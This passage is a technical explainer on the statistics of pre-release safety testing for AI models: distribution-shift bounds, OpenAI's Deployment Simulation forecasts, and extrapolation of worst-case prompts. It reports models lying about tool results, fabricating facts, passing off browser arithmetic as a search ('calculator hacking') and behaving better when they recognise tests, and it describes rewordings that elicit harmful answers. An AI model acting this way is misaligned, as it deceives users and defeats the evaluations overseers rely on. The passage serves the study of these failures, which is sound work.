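In the paper's example, ε = 0.05, ê = 0.01, ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.02, and δ = 0.001 is split equally. The paper prints ln(2000)/(2 × 0.02²) ≈ 10,362, but that expression equals about 9,501 because it uses the whole δ where the theorem requires half. The correct calculation, ln(4000)/(2 × 0.02²), gives N = 10,368 for each sample, close to the printed result. N counts only kept memories. In the paper's navigation tasks, the classifier kept 11% to 13% of the draws, so reaching N would take roughly 81,000 to 95,000 draws.

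More seriously, the theorem describes the estimate as a share of all possible lists, while the tool calculates a share of only the lists it keeps. On an 8×8 grid, the tool kept 11% of the lists, and 13.4% of those led to violations. Those violating lists are about 1.5% of all lists, far outside the stated margin of about one percentage point around 13.4%.

The share of realistic memories is the more useful target, but classifier errors affect it more. If, of all draws, the classifier gets 1% wrong and keeps 11%, its mistakes could make up 9% of the kept memories and shift the estimate by up to 9 percentage points, which exceeds the total error of 5 points allowed in the example.

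The classifier's measured error may not apply to the lists of values drawn in the test. That error comes from held-out examples in the data recorded during training, but the test draws from the whole range of possible values, so most of its lists are unlike any real memory. Hoeffding's inequality covers chance variation in the validation sample, but not a change of distribution. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy on recorded memories could still accept many impossible ones.

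On the smallest grid, the researchers could determine exactly which memories were possible. The exact violation rate was 1.44%, and RNN-ProVe's estimate from a million draws was 1.42%, compared with 23.9% without the classifier. This is good evidence that the classifier worked on this grid. On the 8×8 grid, the reference method used the same learned classifier, so its close agreement with RNN-ProVe tests the sampling but not the classifier. On the 16×16 grid, the reference method ran out of time, and the classifier's measured error rose to 1.6%, twice the estimated violation rate of 0.8%.

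## From test inputs to real use

Even with independent trials and a perfect judge, a test bounds the violation probability only for the input distribution that the tester sampled, and users send other inputs. Let p_test be this probability for test inputs and p_use the probability for users' inputs. By the rule of three, about 3,000 trials without a violation give 95% confidence that p_test is below 0.001. Whether p_use is also low depends on how much the two distributions differ.

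### Carrying a bound over to new inputs

The total variation distance, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. For a network that either breaks the rule on an input or doesn't, "this input leads to a violation" is one such event, so

p_use ≤ p_test + d.

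A language model has a violation probability q(x) for each prompt x. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper on people who adapt to a classifier, proves that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most d, so the bound also applies to the average of q(x).

If p_test is at most 0.001 and d is 0.05, then p_use is at most 0.051. It can reach 0.051 if 5% of real inputs are of a kind the test never included and the network fails on all of them.

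Another bound uses M, the largest factor by which any input becomes more likely in use than in the test. Writing f for the probability of an input,

p_use = Σ f_use(x)q(x) ≤ Σ M f_test(x)q(x) = M p_test.

With M = 5, a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.005, about a tenth of the other figure. Multiplying keeps a small probability small, but M is infinite if real inputs include anything the test could never have drawn. Both bounds are inequalities between fixed numbers, so the confidence level stays at 95%.

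For the earlier driving controller, p is 0.19% if a tenth of the inputs are wet-road and 0.55% if half are. If the test has the first mix, real use has the second, and nothing else differs, then d is 0.4 and M is 5. This gives an additive bound on p_use of 40.2% and a multiplicative bound of 0.95%. The additive bound is loose because it covers the case where every extra wet-road input is a violation.

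### Why testers rarely know d and M

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves the additive bound for the alarm rate of software that screens for AI-written text. It adds that a small sample of real documents cannot certify a value of d without assumptions about the documents. Two samples of long texts will have almost no text in common even if they come from the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show that d is small. The comparison can still show that d is large, because if a classifier labels a share a of the test inputs and a share b of the real ones as "test", then d is at least a − b. A new product has no real inputs to compare.

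M is harder still, because it depends on the single input whose probability rises most. A tester who knew the ratio f_use/f_test for every input could reweight the trials, as in importance sampling, and estimate p_use directly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind, but it assumes the ratio is known, and large ratios may require larger samples.

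The problem is manageable when only the proportions of a few recognisable kinds of input change. In an example from *Available Guardrails* (2026), 6.25% of requests in the evaluation pool are outside the system's scope, compared with 18.18% in the official test mixture. If nothing else differs, d is 0.12 and M is 2.9.

The same paper considers a worse case, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct outcomes change. For example, a chatbot's answer about a tax rate becomes wrong when the rate changes. The input distributions are identical, with d = 0 and M = 1, but p has risen. Monitoring may be slow to detect the change. In the paper's experiment, 2,000 checks detected such a shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time.

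*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) replaces d with a measure of how far the inputs have moved, multiplied by a proven limit on how fast the network's loss can change as the inputs change. This method suits small physical changes, such as a slightly darker camera image. It requires a loss that changes gradually, which rules out a yes-or-no violation that jumps from 0 to 1. The proven limit may also be loose.

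Neither d nor M helps much when users adapt to the network. Suppose a prompt that always breaks the model has a probability of one in a billion under the test distribution. Someone publishes it, and it becomes one in 10,000 of all requests. M is then at least 100,000 and the multiplicative bound is at least 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The additive bound is better if the tester can limit the attackers' share of the traffic. If attackers send at most 1% of requests, p_use is at most 0.011. But this figure assumes that every attack succeeds, so it doesn't measure how well the model resists attacks, and the attackers' share may grow once an attack works.

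Adapting can be as simple as rewording a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model under test, and picked the rewording with the highest estimated probability of a harmful answer. For 100 of the requests, they then drew 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to the original and 100 to the chosen rewording. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the chosen rewordings.

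### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can reduce the gap by drawing test inputs from recent use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced one such method, Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe it in detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

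The method samples random user messages from conversations with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, which the paper calls the prefix, and removes the current model's reply. The new model writes its own reply, and a judge labels whether it is a violation. The share of replies labeled as violations is the forecast of the new model's violation rate. After release, the same judge labels real replies, so the developer can check the forecast. Both rates include the judge's errors, so comparing them does not reveal those errors.

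Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The sample did not cover all real traffic, because they left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data.

They tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content and 9 kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the new forecasts were fixed. The analyses of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

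The simulation was right more often than OpenAI's usual test about whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The usual test is a set of prompts chosen because they had caused violations before. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the usual test in 7. These cases come from three releases, and only four are from GPT-5.4. Three of the usual test's six misses were ties on extremist content, where it had found no violations from either model. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change this much, and over all 27 cases the simulation was right in 20 and the usual test in 16.

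Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a very simple forecast, namely that each rate would stay as it was for GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average, and the test of the hypothesis gave p = 0.66, so it failed. Some of the rates per 100,000 replies were:

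| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it to the user as a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low, while the old rate would have been only 3 times too low. In the average score, the losses on this behaviour and on fabricated facts outweighed a large gain on lying about tools. The simulation had smaller errors than the simple forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9.

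The team also ran an automated audit of the 700,000 real conversations from GPT-5.4 for kinds of misaligned behaviour that were not on the list, and found none. A kind that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in these conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds, the audit therefore rules out any new kind more common than 2.86 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, provided it never misses a kind that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence for that assumption. In a retrospective check, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

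### Sampling error and systematic error

Chance can't explain why the forecast for calculator hacking was so low. The prefixes came from about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three violations. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound is then 3.9 per 100,000, a ninth of the real rate. The forecast for fabricated facts was based on about 250 violations, which gives a relative sampling error of 6%, but the real rate was 2.5 times the forecast. Replaying ten times as many conversations would have reduced the sampling error without correcting the forecasts.

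Across all the forecasts, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors about ten times greater. Sampling error, the only part a confidence bound covers, is about 50% when the expected number of violations is four and 10% when it is a hundred. If the simulation is typically off by a factor of 1.5 for other reasons, collecting hundreds of violations does little to improve the forecast.

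To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and prompts matched real use, so any remaining difference in rates came from the simulated environment, such as tools that respond differently. Comparing this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, isolates the effect of the prompts. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between their software for generating replies and the version in ChatGPT.

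In the earlier bounds, a wrong environment counts as a change in the system, so no value of d or M for the prompts would cover it. The factor of 2.5 is some evidence of how much a change of prompts matters from one release to the next, but it is the largest of 20 observed values, not an upper limit. The paper warns against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

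Rates can also change while the same model is in use. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more within one model's period of use than they changed from one model to the next, partly because the system prompt was updated. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

Older prompts from another source gave worse forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. An outside auditor can therefore roughly estimate the rates without private data.

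For software agents, the environment is harder to reproduce, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, the team had a language model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. Given one real and one simulated continuation, another model then tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked the conversation, code and records.

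### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. The trials then measure its behaviour under observation, and running more of them doesn't correct for the difference from real use.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish different tests from real use by giving it full transcripts of its own earlier work and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It answered "evaluation" for 5.38% of real conversations, 5.12% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

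GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, so the differences in these rates come from the inputs and the tools around the model. The rates therefore imply that d is at least 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.93, for each group of traditional evaluations, which puts the additive bound on p_use above 93%.

Suppose a model never breaks the rule when it recognises a test, and otherwise breaks it with probability v. If it recognises 99% of the test inputs, p_test is 0.01v, so an upper bound of 0.1% on p_test allows v to be as high as 10%. In real use, the model mistakes about 5% of inputs for tests, so p_use could be about 9.5%, nearly a hundred times the bound. With simulated conversations, p_test and p_use would be almost equal.

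A model may be able to recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of being in an alignment evaluation. They found them in 26.8% of tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated conversations. The judge also rated such thoughts as influencing the model's decisions more in the alignment evaluations. This search would miss a model that kept these thoughts out of its written reasoning.

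Similar recognition rates also don't prove that simulated and real conversations are equivalent. The rates of 5.38% and 5.12% differ by only 0.26 percentage points, but both come from a single general detector of evaluations, and another detector might separate the two groups easily. The calculator hacking forecast shows that the two environments could lead to very different behaviour.

### How volume turns rare violations into expected ones

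Even if p_use is known and tiny, heavy use can make violations almost certain. Like a test of N trials, N independent uses are all clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np),

where Np is the expected number of violations. With p at one in a million and a million uses a day, the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one violation on a given day is 63%. Angell and colleagues use these figures but approximate the probability by Np, which gives 1. That approximation works only when Np is well below 1. After a week, the chance is 99.9%.

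The expected number of violations matters more for minor harms, but for a catastrophe the chance of even one matters more. To keep that chance below 5%, p must be below about 0.051/N. Showing this with a zero-failure test at 95% confidence takes about 58N clean trials, so a billion uses would require about 58 billion.

If people repeat the same prompts, violations cluster, so the chance of having none is higher than the formula gives.

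*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also says that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at the scale of real use. OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Estimating the frequency of rarer behaviours requires either the rare-event methods described earlier or extrapolation.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

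Jones and colleagues extrapolate from q(x), the probability that prompt x leads to a violation. A test of 1,000 prompts may produce no violations, but values such as q = 0.0003 for one prompt and q = 0.0001 for another still help estimate how high q might go among 100,000 prompts.

Let Q(n) be the value of q that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n prompts. The method converts each q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. It assumes that among the riskiest prompts, the share S(ψ) of prompts with a score above ψ satisfies

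ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative. The tester fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) n^(1/a),

so −ln Q(n) falls by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this example, it halves:

| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
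| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, ln S is approximately linear in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues argue that this family should fit, by analogy with how language models improve with training, but they don't prove it.

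The same forecast can also predict the chance of at least one violation when each of n prompts gets one answer. If the prompts have violation probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, this chance is 1 − (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − qₙ). It can be high even when none of the individual probabilities is.

The test of the method used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Between 100 and 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, q was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes far less computation to calculate than sampling answers does. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were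 much further off. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The probabilities in that experiment were much higher, which leaves less room for large relative errors.

The forecast was too low in a third of cases, so it is not a 95% upper confidence bound, which would be too low in at most 5%. It comes from a best-fitting line through ten points, with no allowance for chance variation in those points or for a tail that isn't straight. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also assume that inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and they did not study users who adapt.

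Even when test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, a small test set may miss the prompts that matter most. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind that always causes a violation. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these, and the ten highest scores then come entirely from other kinds of prompt. Among 100,000 prompts in use, about ten will be of the dangerous kind.

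Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail on real prompts too. They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It was too low by a factor of about 60 in one example, which they chose because the error was large. They propose training the model until its riskiest prompts follow a straight line. Doing this with small changes to one model reduced the squared error on new sets of toxic prompts by a factor of about 3.

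They also prove that two distributions can be very close by some standard measures and still have very different worst cases. The proof replaces about two in every N prompts with far riskier ones. This adds at most 2/N to d, so the average p barely changes, but the worst of N prompts in use will probably be one of the new ones. A limit on how much more likely any prompt can become is more useful here. If no prompt becomes more than M times as likely, the tester can forecast the worst of MN prompts instead of N. In the example above, M = 5 raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 14% to 29%. This forecast is still subject to the same errors as before.

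In their 2026 follow-up, Angell and colleagues replaced the single harmful sentence with importance sampling estimates of q for any harmful answer. They took 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings each, 7,725 prompts in all, and put a random 30% in a test set and the rest in a "deployment" set. Instead of fitting a line, they used the share F(τ) of test prompts with q at or below a threshold τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is then

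1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They report that these predictions closely matched the results in the deployment set. Their task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The 25 rewordings of each request were also split at random between the two sets, so almost every request in the deployment set had some wordings in the test set. The experiment therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but it doesn't test new kinds of request.

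The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the highest q in the test set. For any τ above that value, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for every n. By the rule of three, however, if none of about 2,300 test prompts is above τ, up to 0.13% of all prompts could still be above it. If the true share were that high, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of the roughly 5,400 deployment prompts was above τ.
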